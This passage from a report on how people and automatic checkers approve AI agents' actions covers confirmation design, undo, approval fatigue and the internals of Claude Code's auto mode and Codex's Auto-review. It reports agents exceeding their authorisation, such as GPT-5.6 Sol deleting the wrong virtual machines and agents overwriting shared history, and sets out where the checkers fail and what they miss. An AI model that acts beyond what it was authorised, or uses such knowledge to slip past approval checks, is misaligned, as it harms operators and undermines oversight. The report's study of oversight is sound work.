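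The monitor could also block actions without asking anyone. With one small model as the agent, unsafe effects fell from 52 of 120 attacked runs to 6, and completed harmless tasks fell from 104 of 120 to 100. But the monitor needs a full record. When some events were missing, it detected only 64% of the cumulative violations, and blocking every "unknown" cut completion of harmless tasks to 77%.

### Effects in plain language

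A study of cryptocurrency wallets also supports describing a request's effects. Users sign requests to act on a blockchain, which often look like computer code, and they usually can't reverse the result. In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) compared a standard wallet screen with one that added a plain description, such as permission for a named service to spend up to 100 units of a currency. With the description, approvals of a request for unlimited spending fell from 36.5% to 9.8%, and approvals of a phishing request fell from 32.7% to 17.7%.

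People also became more willing to approve harmless requests. The share who signed an ordinary login rose from 61.5% to 86.3%, so the new screen didn't just make everyone more cautious. It also had coloured risk labels, which participants mentioned more than anything else, so the improvement can't be attributed to the wording alone. The paper reports 64 people in each group, although its percentages fit groups of 52 and 51.

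A good description also identifies what the action will affect. Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025), guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends listing each affected resource by its unique identifier, explaining the possible consequences, and labelling the button with the action, such as "Delete". When a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete virtual machines 1 to 3, it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7. A confirmation request that listed those numbers would have exposed the substitution, whereas "Delete three virtual machines?" would still have matched the user's instruction.

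### Predicting what an action will do

A confirmation request can describe an action's effect only if some part of the system can predict it. This is harder when an agent operates ordinary apps, where tapping a button may save a draft or send it to a hundred people.

Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024), in *From Interaction to Impact*, asked 12 experts to help classify the effects of actions on a phone. They then collected 250 recorded examples and had annotators sort them by how much control they would want. An agent could carry out minimal-impact actions alone. Moderate-impact actions needed a confirmation or a summary, such as the contents of a shopping cart. People wanted to perform significant actions themselves, such as permanently deleting an account. The best model available in 2024 matched the annotators' level 58.4% of the time. Models often overestimated the impact, and one rated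 clearing an empty calculator history as significant.

In *SeerGuard*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe the next screen before the agent acts. It answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about that screen correctly, compared with 72.7% for GPT-5.1 and 83.2% for people. People also often misjudge what a tap will do, which is a reason not to rely on button labels alone. The model identified 79% of risky phone sessions, but about a third of its alarms were false.

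Even a correct prediction of an action's effect doesn't show whether the operator authorised it. *SeerGuard*'s training data includes a request to buy a white T-shirt, and labels the tap on "checkout" as unsafe because it leads to an unauthorised payment. The operator had asked for the shirt, so the agent needed a confirmation that showed the shirt and its price. *PrecogUI* (2026), on another system for predicting screens, makes the same distinction and recommends explicit confirmation for transactions and other irreversible actions.

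### Previews and dry runs

When an agent proposes a change to a document, the system can often show the effect directly with a diff, which marks the lines the agent would add and remove. The operator then needn't compare two full versions. A diff works well for a contract in which one figure changes, but it is less helpful for a spreadsheet formula, because the totals that depend on the altered cell may matter more than the cell itself.

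A dry run goes further by simulating the action and reporting the result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends showing the predicted changes and letting the user approve or modify them before the agent carries out the action. The dry run itself must have no effects. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested two previews of file edits and found that both left the original files unchanged.

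Even an accurate simulation can go out of date before the action takes place. *WalletProbe* (2025) examined ten wallet extensions that simulate a transaction before the user signs it. An attacker could mislead users of all ten by inserting another transaction that changed the outcome. A fare can also change without an attacker, so a purchase preview should show when the agent read the price, and the agent should ask for approval again if the price rises.

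### What "undo" covers

Many operators would approve an action more readily if they could reverse it later, so a request should explain what reversing it would involve. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, which the last column applies to the Lisbon trip.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | The trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No effect | Nothing | Act | Loading a fare page |
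| Restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state | Act, then notify | Editing a private itinerary |
| Compensable | A known remedy at a limited cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget | A package with a £50 cancellation fee |
| Hard to recover | Another person or an outside process | Ask each time | Getting the airline to correct a name |
| Irreversible | No adequate remedy | Never act alone | Emailing the organisers |

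A change can be undone exactly only if the system saved the whole earlier state, the agent or operator has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a message from a public forum doesn't meet the last condition, because people may already have read it.

An undo command can also cause damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later change by someone else, and then restored the file to its original state. This erased the other person's work every time. A procedure that merged the versions kept the later work when it was in a separate paragraph, and left the file unchanged when both edits were on the same line. Restoring a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three recovered an unsaved draft from a rich text editor.

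People also disagree about what counts as reversible. In a study by Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, the first two annotators agreed on the type of reversibility in only 55.5% of cases. In Waghmare and Sufi's study, one of the two researchers reviewed 148 tools with help from an AI and agreed with the draft classification for 75. He rated 67 of the others as harder to undo than the draft had. A "reversible" label is therefore less useful than the actual terms, such as "free cancellation until 6 March, then £120".

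Few agent systems offer a way to undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in 27, and even fewer could reverse an outside effect such as a payment. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a dialog that previews which completed steps the system can restore and marks those it can't. If an email has already gone out, the best alternative may be to offer a draft correction.

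Some services provide an undo window, during which the operator can still cancel. Gmail's "Undo Send", for example, holds a message for a few seconds before sending it. This helps an operator who notices a wrong name just after clicking, but not one who leaves the agent to work and returns an hour later.

### Making a severe action harder to approve

A designer can also slow the operator down. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested devices that block a risky choice until the user has waited or done something. In one experiment, people reviewing online games were asked to install software from "Miicr0s0ft". One device made them retype the publisher's name, with pasting disabled. The researchers expected this to be annoying and thought it might suit cases where a mistake would be especially serious. Across two experiments, their preferred devices cut the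 share of people who made the less safe choice by up to half.

In another experiment, participants answered the same dialog many times before its key field changed. Those who had to pause or interact with the dialog were two to three times as likely as others to make an informed decision. *Harder to Ignore?*, by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, repeated the test, showing the dialog either a few times or many times before the change. With an ordinary dialog, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. More repetition had no such effect with the two designs that forced people to interact with the field that changed.

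Asking the operator to type the recipient's address or the amount is therefore more useful than asking them to type "CONFIRM", because it makes them read the part that could be wrong. Retyping "report.csv" would not have protected the auditor's client, though, because the error was in the file's contents, not its name. The extra step also takes time, so it is better to reserve it for actions such as deleting an account than to add it to every purchase. Cloudscape Design System similarly recommends a simple approval for adding tags and an additional confirmation for permanent deletion.

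### Changing a proposal

A yes-or-no choice works poorly when a proposal is nearly right. An operator who rejects the £846 package because of the hotel hasn't told the agent whether to keep the flights. Tang and colleagues found that people often reject a wrong plan without saying what would correct it. An edit control lets the operator mark the hotel as the problem and leave the rest unchanged.

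Participants in the ledger and wallet studies could only accept or refuse, so neither study measures the benefit of editing. An operator might change one detail without seeing what else it affects. For example, moving the return flight by a day could add a hotel night and push the total above £900. After an edit like this, the agent should recalculate the effect and show a new request.

The operator also needs enough information to choose between similar options. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents about to make irreversible changes to retail customers' records, and found that asking the user helped only when the answer could distinguish between the records. If the operator knows two people called Ana Silva, they will say yes to "Send this to Ana Silva?" whichever one the agent has picked. Adding "conference registration desk" or "your former landlord" lets the operator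 check that the agent has picked the right one. A shop's agent has to be more careful, because listing every matching customer would reveal other people's details.

### The Lisbon purchase, before and after

A bare request to buy the package might read, "The agent wants to complete a purchase. Allow or deny?" The version below, which uses invented travel details, applies the ledger's principles and adds the terms for undoing the purchase.

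| Part of the request | What the operator sees |
| --- | --- |
| Your limit | "Under £900", for the flights and three hotel nights |
| Action | Pay £846 with the card ending 2291, for one traveller |
| Dates | Arrive Tuesday 9 March, 17:20; leave Friday 12 March, 18:05 |
| Opening session | Wednesday 10 March, 09:00 (link to the conference page) |
| Already paid for this trip | £0 |
| Effect | Total spending of £846, which is £54 under your limit; no refund if you cancel |
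| Not confirmed | Whether the fare includes a cabin bag |
| Buttons | "Pay £846", "Change the booking", "Don't buy" |

The request shows the arrival date next to the date of the opening session, so the operator can spot a booking for the wrong week without looking anything up. The link lets them check the date. The request mentions the cabin bag because a £60 baggage fee would bring the total to £906, and an operator who travels with a bag may want to settle that first.

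If the request lists earlier payments, the user can see when the agent is about to pay twice for the same package because the booking site hung after the first payment. The bare prompt would look the same both times, but the fuller request would show that £846 had already been paid and that the second payment would take total spending £792 over the limit. The system has to get the earlier payment from the card's records, because an agent that knew it had paid would presumably not try again.

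This request would probably take the operator half a minute to read, which is reasonable for a non-refundable £846 payment. The request to approve the email to the organisers can be much shorter. It should show the address, the full draft and a note that the agent can't recall the email once it is sent, and it should let the operator delete the sentence about the hotel directly in the draft.

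## How well people judge the requests they approve

Even a clear request helps only if the operator reads it. Someone who has approved forty requests that afternoon may click "Pay £846" without looking at the dates. Psychologists have studied such lapses since the 1940s and describe several mechanisms, which can occur together but have different remedies.

### Habituation, automation bias and the vigilance decrement

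Habituation means responding less to something after seeing it repeatedly, without deciding to ignore it. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned the brains of people looking at security warnings. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed 15 people through a working week. Each day they saw 40 warnings four times each, in a scanner that also tracked their eyes. The average number of points their eyes rested on fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. New images each day helped the researchers separate habituation from tiredness. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline.

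Vance and colleagues then tested whether people's choices changed too. For three weeks, 102 students installed phone apps from a special store. The researchers told them to refuse any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting photos or charging a credit card. The students had passed a quiz on these permissions and knew they could lose course credit for ignoring the instruction. When the warning always looked the same, the share of risky apps they refused fell from 87% to 55%. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so people can habituate without getting many requests.

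Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other available information. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored gauges and a map in a simple flight simulator. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For another six events, the aid's instructions contradicted the gauges or map. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter of students followed all six.

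These students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. They also did better overall than the students without it, responding correctly to about 89 events compared with 84. Following the aid usually led to the right response, but it failed on the few occasions when they needed to check the instructions. Someone approving an agent's proposals is in much the same position, since accepting them is usually right.

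The vigilance decrement is a decline in how often people detect rare signals during a long watch. In 1948 Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer move in equal steps around a dial and reported the occasional double step. Their performance had declined after half an hour. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, compares early results from three laboratories. Detection rates started between about 67% and 85% and fell to between just over 50% and 75% during watches of up to two hours. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

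Mackworth's task is closer to watching an agent's log for trouble than to answering permission prompts. A prompt interrupts the operator and waits for an answer, so the operator can't miss it the way people can miss a double step. But people who approve a long run of requests also have to spot a rare danger among many harmless events, and their attention may decline in the same way.

### Which warnings people heed

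People do heed some warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed users. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (a site that imitates another to steal passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
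| Site's identity not confirmed | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct. Identity warnings often result from a badly configured server, so a user who ignores one is often right to do so. Users therefore seem to respond differently to these warnings partly because they have learned sensibly from experience.

The most common identity error in Chrome also had the highest click-through rate, at 81.8%, compared with 57.4% for expired certificates. About half of the users who clicked through did so within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of warning fatigue. But the error appears on every visit to an affected site, so some of these users may have known the site and expected the warning.

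Design can change these rates considerably. Google later redesigned Chrome's identity warning. According to Help Net Security's *Browser security warning redesigned with partial success*, the share of people who heeded it rose from 30.9% to 58.3% in an experiment, and from 37% to 62% in ordinary use. Users didn't understand the new warning any better, but it made the safe choice more prominent and the unsafe one less so. That works for a browser because people usually lose little by leaving a suspicious page. A design that nudged an agent's operator towards "Deny" would also lead them to reject many actions they had asked for.

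Habits can carry over from one kind of dialog to another. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept*, tested versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People were more likely to consent when the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, which most of them had presumably accepted many times. Operators may therefore click "Allow" out of habit the first time they see an agent's prompt, if it looks like the notices they dismiss every day. In the same study, polite wording and buttons that stressed a free choice made people less likely to consent. *(Un)informed Consent*, which reports experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website, found that people responded more often to a cookie notice when it appeared in the lower left of the screen.

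### The test with 1,053 people

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published by Claude Code's maker, Anthropic, reports the largest test of how people approve an agent's actions. It compares human approval with a permission checker that the company was about to turn on for most subscribers. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the test and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

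The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The permission checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

With a sample this large, chance alone would move the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way. But the figure may not apply to people working on their own projects. The testers had no code or data of their own at risk. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory study of browser warnings in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task. If Anthropic's testers felt the same way, operators with something to lose would catch more. However, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and a real mistake may look much less alarming than the planted command.

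Swapping only one prompt per tester kept danger rare, as it is in ordinary work. But each tester then contributed only one result, so the early and late catch rates come from different people. Testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and the late group may have contained more of them. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to make the swap or how many testers saw it late. So some of the fall from 17% to 5% could reflect differences between the groups rather than the effect of seeing fifty prompts.

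Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless prompts. In everyday use, people reject about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers rejected harmless prompts about that often, then catching 5% of dangerous ones is barely better than rejecting prompts at random at the same rate.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish a low figure for human review, since it was promoting the alternative. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, software developer Simon Willison (2026) asked for "more independent confirmation" of the company's results on planted instructions, though he accepted that people tire of being asked to confirm actions. Independent researchers should also repeat the test of human review, preferably with developers working in their own projects. Research on habituation, which has no connection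 to the product, points in the same direction as Anthropic's result, so a repeat is more likely to change the estimated size of the problem than to show that there isn't one.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many of them click without reading. The approval rate alone can't establish this. If 1% of an agent's requests are dangerous, a careful reviewer who blocks all of those and 2% of the harmless ones will approve 97% of requests, and so will someone who reads nothing and rejects 3% at random.

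Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. This suggests that users of the same product can scrutinize what it asks them to approve, but plans differ from permission prompts in several ways. A plan covers more decisions, is easier to understand than a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), and appears less often. Users probably also have more reasons to reject a plan, since they may prefer another approach even when the plan is sound.

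Planting dangerous requests gives a better measure of reviewers' judgment, because the researcher knows which requests they should have blocked. The table compares the share of dangerous requests that reviewers caught in three such experiments.

| Experiment | Share of requests that were dangerous | Catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hossain and colleagues, bare prompt | 50% | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ledger | 50% | 76% |
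| Vance and colleagues, unchanging warning | 37% | 87% at the start, 55% after three weeks |
| Anthropic | One per session | 17% early, 5% after 50 prompts |

Reviewers caught far more of the dangerous requests when these were common, but the experiments differed in other ways. Hossain and colleagues' participants had only 12 requests to judge and no other task, while Anthropic's testers had coding to do, which each prompt delayed. How rare the dangerous requests were probably explains some of the difference, but this comparison can't show how much.

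Vigilance research isolates the effect better. In 1969 Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds. The researchers varied how often one disc was slightly larger, from 2% to 36% of rows. As *The vigilance decrement* describes, people detected a larger share of the odd discs when these were more common. They also more often reported an odd disc when there was none.

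Signal detection theory explains this by separating sensitivity from the criterion. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell a signal from a harmless event, and the criterion is how much evidence they require before reporting a signal. When signals are rare, people require more evidence, so they miss a larger share of them even if their sensitivity is unchanged.

A perfectly attentive reviewer should do the same. As before, let p be the chance that a proposed action is right, L the loss from approving a wrong one, and G the cost of blocking a right one. Let r be how many times likelier the details on the screen would be if the action were wrong than if it were right. Blocking is the better choice when

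(1 − p) · r · L > p · G, or r > [p / (1 − p)] · (G / L)

Suppose L is £1,000 and G is £200. If half of all requests are wrong, the reviewer should block whenever r is above 0.2, which includes many requests that look slightly more right than wrong. If one request in a hundred is wrong, the reviewer should block only when r is above 19.8. A reviewer could therefore be right to block a request with an odd detail in an experiment and right to approve a request with the same detail at work.

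The rarity of dangerous requests can't explain most of Anthropic's result, because a clearly dangerous command is strong evidence of danger to anyone who reads it. The testers either didn't take in the text or didn't care what happened in the test environment. But when danger is rare enough, the expected losses prevented by reading a request don't justify the attention it takes, so an operator who skims isn't necessarily careless.

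### Reviewers of agent-written code

Coding agents also submit pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code base that a person reviews before accepting. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these on the code-hosting site GitHub in 2025. It compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half, 11,429 reviews in all. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

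The reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on specific lines, averaging 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the last tenth. The typical time between a proposal and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu, Jia and colleagues attribute mainly to a longer queue. They conclude that the pattern fits habituation under a growing workload better than a reasonable increase in trust.

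The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If the agents' code improved during those months, careful reviewers would also have approved more of it and found less to comment on. Yu, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. They found that the typical size of a proposal stayed the same, but a proposal can improve without getting shorter.

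Approval of human-written proposals in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient. But if the agents had improved, approval would also have risen for their proposals and not for human-written ones. Another analysis linked the rise in approvals to each reviewer's experience and not to the calendar date, though the two effects are hard to separate because each reviewer gains experience over time.

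*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a later paper on the same reviewers, confirmed the rise in approvals and found that it was gradual. The reviewers made fewer comments, but there was no consistent sign that the remaining ones had become vaguer, more repetitive or less useful, and their average length hardly changed. When the wording did change, it tended to do so after the approval rate had changed, so a team couldn't rely on it as an early warning.

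These reviews show that people approve more agent-written code as they gain experience, but not whether they are wrong to do so. Finding out would require planting faults in the code to see whether people catch them, or recording how many approved changes later caused trouble.

### Fewer prompts

The most direct remedy for approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. Experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues support this, since people who had seen a dialog many times were much less likely to notice a change in it. Rest also helps. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which a 30-second break every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection.

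An agent that asks less often leaves more actions unreviewed. In Anthropic's test, reviewers caught 17% of dangerous actions early on and 5% later, when they were tired. If fewer prompts restored the rate to 17%, reviewers would catch more dangerous actions overall as long as at least 30% of those actions still triggered a prompt, because 30% of 17% is about 5%. Even a fairly crude rule for choosing what to ask about could achieve that. This assumes that the number of prompts caused the whole decline, which the test doesn't establish, and either way most dangerous actions would still get through.

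People who get too many prompts often remove them. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. This reduces interruptions, but users may also remove prompts that matter.

### Varied prompts

Warnings hold attention longer when their appearance keeps changing. In Vance and colleagues' field test, some students saw warnings that varied in colour, symbols and movement, with a new set of four designs every four days. Other students saw a warning that never changed. Both groups refused 87% of the risky apps at first. After three weeks, the rate had fallen to 76% for students who saw the varied warnings and 55% for the others.

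The students only had to spot one of four permissions they had learned in advance. To recognise a dangerous command, an operator has to understand what it does, and changing the background colour doesn't provide that understanding. Varying how requests look should help most when the operator can see the problem at a glance, as with a payment to an unfamiliar name.

### Planted tests, instructions and training

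An organisation could also plant harmless imitations of dangerous requests and tell operators when they miss one. Mackworth's results suggest that this feedback would help. Baddeley and Colquhoun's suggest that operators would catch more dangerous requests if they saw them more often, but would also wrongly block more safe ones. If one real request in 1,000 is dangerous, planting one imitation in every 20 requests would make apparently dangerous requests about fifty times as common. Anthropic used planted commands only to measure its testers, so it is unclear how well they would work as training for operators. They would at least show each operator their own catch rate, which a record of approvals can't show.

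Yu, Jia and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals by the same person. They haven't tested either measure.

Telling people to be careful seems to achieve little. In a second experiment in Skitka's report, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no difference, and neither did adding a second crew member, although that person also had arithmetic problems to solve. Students taught that they must check every instruction followed an average of 3.31 of the six wrong ones, compared with 3.84 for those with the normal training, a difference too small to rule out chance. Training that explained how people over-rely on such aids reduced the number to 2.59, but it didn't help students notice events that the aid had missed.

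A line such as "Please review carefully" above the approval buttons is unlikely to prevent mistaken approvals. Requiring a second approver may not help much if both people see the same recommendation and have other work to do.

### Forced delays

The pauses and forced interactions that Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested improved people's decisions, but extra clicks alone seem to do much less. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed their warnings more often. Firefox's identity warning took three clicks, and 84% of people who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that users decide once and then click as many times as necessary. The two browsers have different users and different warnings, so comparing them isn't a controlled test of extra clicks.

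Delays also add up if the agent asks often. Waiting ten seconds at each of 50 prompts would take more than eight minutes, which would give operators a good reason to turn the prompts off if they can.

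## Letting an automatic checker approve routine actions

An operator tired of approval prompts can turn them off, which leaves nobody reviewing the agent's actions, or let a permission checker do the reviewing. Claude Code gained a checker in March 2026, in a setting called auto mode, and OpenAI added a similar feature, Auto-review, to Codex in April. In both products, a second language model judges proposed actions, and the operator hears about only a few of them.

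Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a separate reviewer, rather than the agent itself, should approve the agent's actions. OpenAI optimises the main agent to finish tasks, which creates pressure to treat approval as an obstacle. A reviewer that only approves or denies actions has no task to finish, and OpenAI can test it separately.

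### How auto mode reaches a decision

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of Claude Code's documentation, describes a fixed order of steps in which the first that applies determines the outcome.

The operator's own rules come first, and ordinary software enforces them. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and an allow rule lets the action run. Auto mode sets aside the broadest allow rules, such as one that allows every command starting with "python", which permits any program the agent can write in that language. Anthropic found in June 2026 that nearly half of active command-line users had a rule this broad.

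Most read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder go ahead without review. Developers usually keep these files under version control, so they can see and reverse an edit afterwards. The checker, which Anthropic calls a classifier, reviews almost everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services.

The checker reads the operator's messages, the project's file of standing instructions, and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that it doesn't receive the agent's own messages because the agent might write a persuasive but false justification, such as that the operator had already approved a deletion. Tool outputs are also withheld, because they can contain planted instructions. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to a website, the checker never reads it. The checker only has to recognise that the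 agent is about to send passwords to an outside address and that the operator didn't ask for this.

Leaving out tool outputs also makes some actions harder to judge. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the checker can't determine whether that ID came from a search or the agent made it up. When Anthropic included both the messages and the outputs, the checker did worse on a set of real cases where Claude had overstepped. A version that read only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions users had clearly requested. Claude Code now makes a small exception. Before running a command that could discard unsaved changes, it looks for such changes itself and gives the checker the result.

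The checker works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. At those rates, an agent doing nothing wrong would be blocked twenty times in about 235 actions with the first stage alone, or in about 5,000 with both.

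The second stage also clears some actions it should have stopped. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% with the first stage to 17% with both. With so few cases, the true rate with both stages could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

### Hard denials, soft denials and the return to prompts

Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* divides the checker's rules into hard and soft denials. A hard denial blocks an action even if the operator asked for it. The built-in hard denial covers sending code or secrets to outsiders, so an operator who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. A soft denial no longer applies if the operator's message specifically describes the action. For example, "force-push this branch" permits the agent to overwrite that branch's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not.

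An operator can also set a limit in conversation. If they write "don't push until I review", the checker blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow, and the agent can't lift the limit by deciding that the review has happened. But the checker rereads the conversation each time, so the limit disappears if compressing the conversation removes that message. Summer Yue lost her instruction to wait in the same way. A deny rule survives compression because Claude Code stores it outside the conversation.

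Claude can also delegate part of a task to another agent. Claude's instruction looks to the second agent like a message from the operator, so everything in it appears authorised. The checker therefore reviews the instruction before the second agent starts, and then reviews its actions as it works.

When the checker blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the operator. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the ordinary prompts return. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks. The operator can resume auto mode by approving the action in the prompt. In an unattended run, Claude skips the blocked action and continues with the rest of its work.

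### Auto-review at the edge of the sandbox

Codex normally works inside a sandbox and needs approval to act outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as changing who reviews such actions, without giving the agent new permissions.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it reviews | Most actions except reads and edits in the project folder | Actions that would otherwise prompt the operator, mainly those outside the sandbox |
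| Agent's messages to the operator | Left out | Included |
| Tool outputs | Left out | Included, in shortened form |
| When it stops | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| What happens then | Prompts return | The current turn ends |

Codex's reviewer can also run read-only checks, for instance to find out what a command would delete. This gives it more information than Claude Code's checker has, but also exposes it to text that an attacker may have written. An operator can override a denial for one exact action. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which can refuse again if OpenAI's or the organisation's policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

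Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of automatic review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the operator after the other three, so the operator was interrupted three times instead of 720.

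Like the 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users, this 99% doesn't by itself show how careful the reviewer is. Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic cases where an agent went too far, for example by weakening security settings. It never reviews actions inside the sandbox, where an agent can still delete a file the operator needed.

### What a human reviewer adds to the checker

Anthropic's main evidence for auto mode comes from the experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught 13.6% of the planted commands, and their catch rate fell as sessions went on. The checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate stayed flat as sessions went on. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked six that it allowed. The remaining figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

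| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checker blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Checker allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the human reviewer and the checker had both reviewed every command, and either could block it, they would have stopped 943. That is a catch rate of 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the checker alone and 13.6% for the human alone.

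If people and the checker made unrelated mistakes, the testers should have caught about 13.6% of the 116 commands that the checker allowed, or nearly 16. They caught only six, perhaps because the commands that got past the checker also looked less alarming to people.

That extra review is worth little here, according to the formula for the value of a confirmation. Suppose again that one proposal in a hundred would lose £1,000 and that each request takes £2 worth of attention. Asking a person to review everything the checker reviews would catch 6 more of every 1,053 bad proposals, which saves about 6p per request.

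The figure comes from people who had to answer every prompt. Someone who saw only the few actions a checker was unsure about might read them more carefully, but the experiment didn't test this. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the checker blocked in this test. Its 0.4% false-block rate comes from employees' tool calls in an evaluation published in March, and Anthropic has since changed both the checker's rules and the model that runs it.

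Adversarial testing of both products found dangerous actions that the checkers would approve, and neither company presents its checker as a guarantee of safety.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also studied real use of Claude Code in May and June 2026. It examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A harm score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

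Users chose their own mode, so this was not a randomised comparison. Someone changing a live payment system can do far more damage than someone writing a small game, and has more reason to approve each step by hand. Auto mode also requires a fairly recent model, while people using manual approval could be running older ones. Some of the difference could therefore come from the work or the model.

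The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose that 6 in every 10,000 sessions cause serious harm in either mode, and that the systems flag all 6, but flag 95 sessions per 10,000 in manual mode and 250 in auto mode. Harmful sessions would then make up 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions, even though auto mode had prevented no harm. Anthropic doesn't report how often its systems flagged each kind of session, so the published percentages can't rule this out.

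Auto mode is at a disadvantage in this comparison in one respect, because its sessions run longer without interruption and so give the agent more time to do something harmful in each. The result is encouraging for auto mode, but the experiment with planted commands is much stronger evidence because people and the checker judged the same actions.

### Actions that are wrong only because of an unstated limit

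In most of the misses that Anthropic examined among its 52 real cases, the checker correctly identified the danger, for instance that the agent was about to overwrite shared history. It then treated something the user had said, such as "clean up the PR", as permission. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the checker's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change it tried outweighed the benefits.

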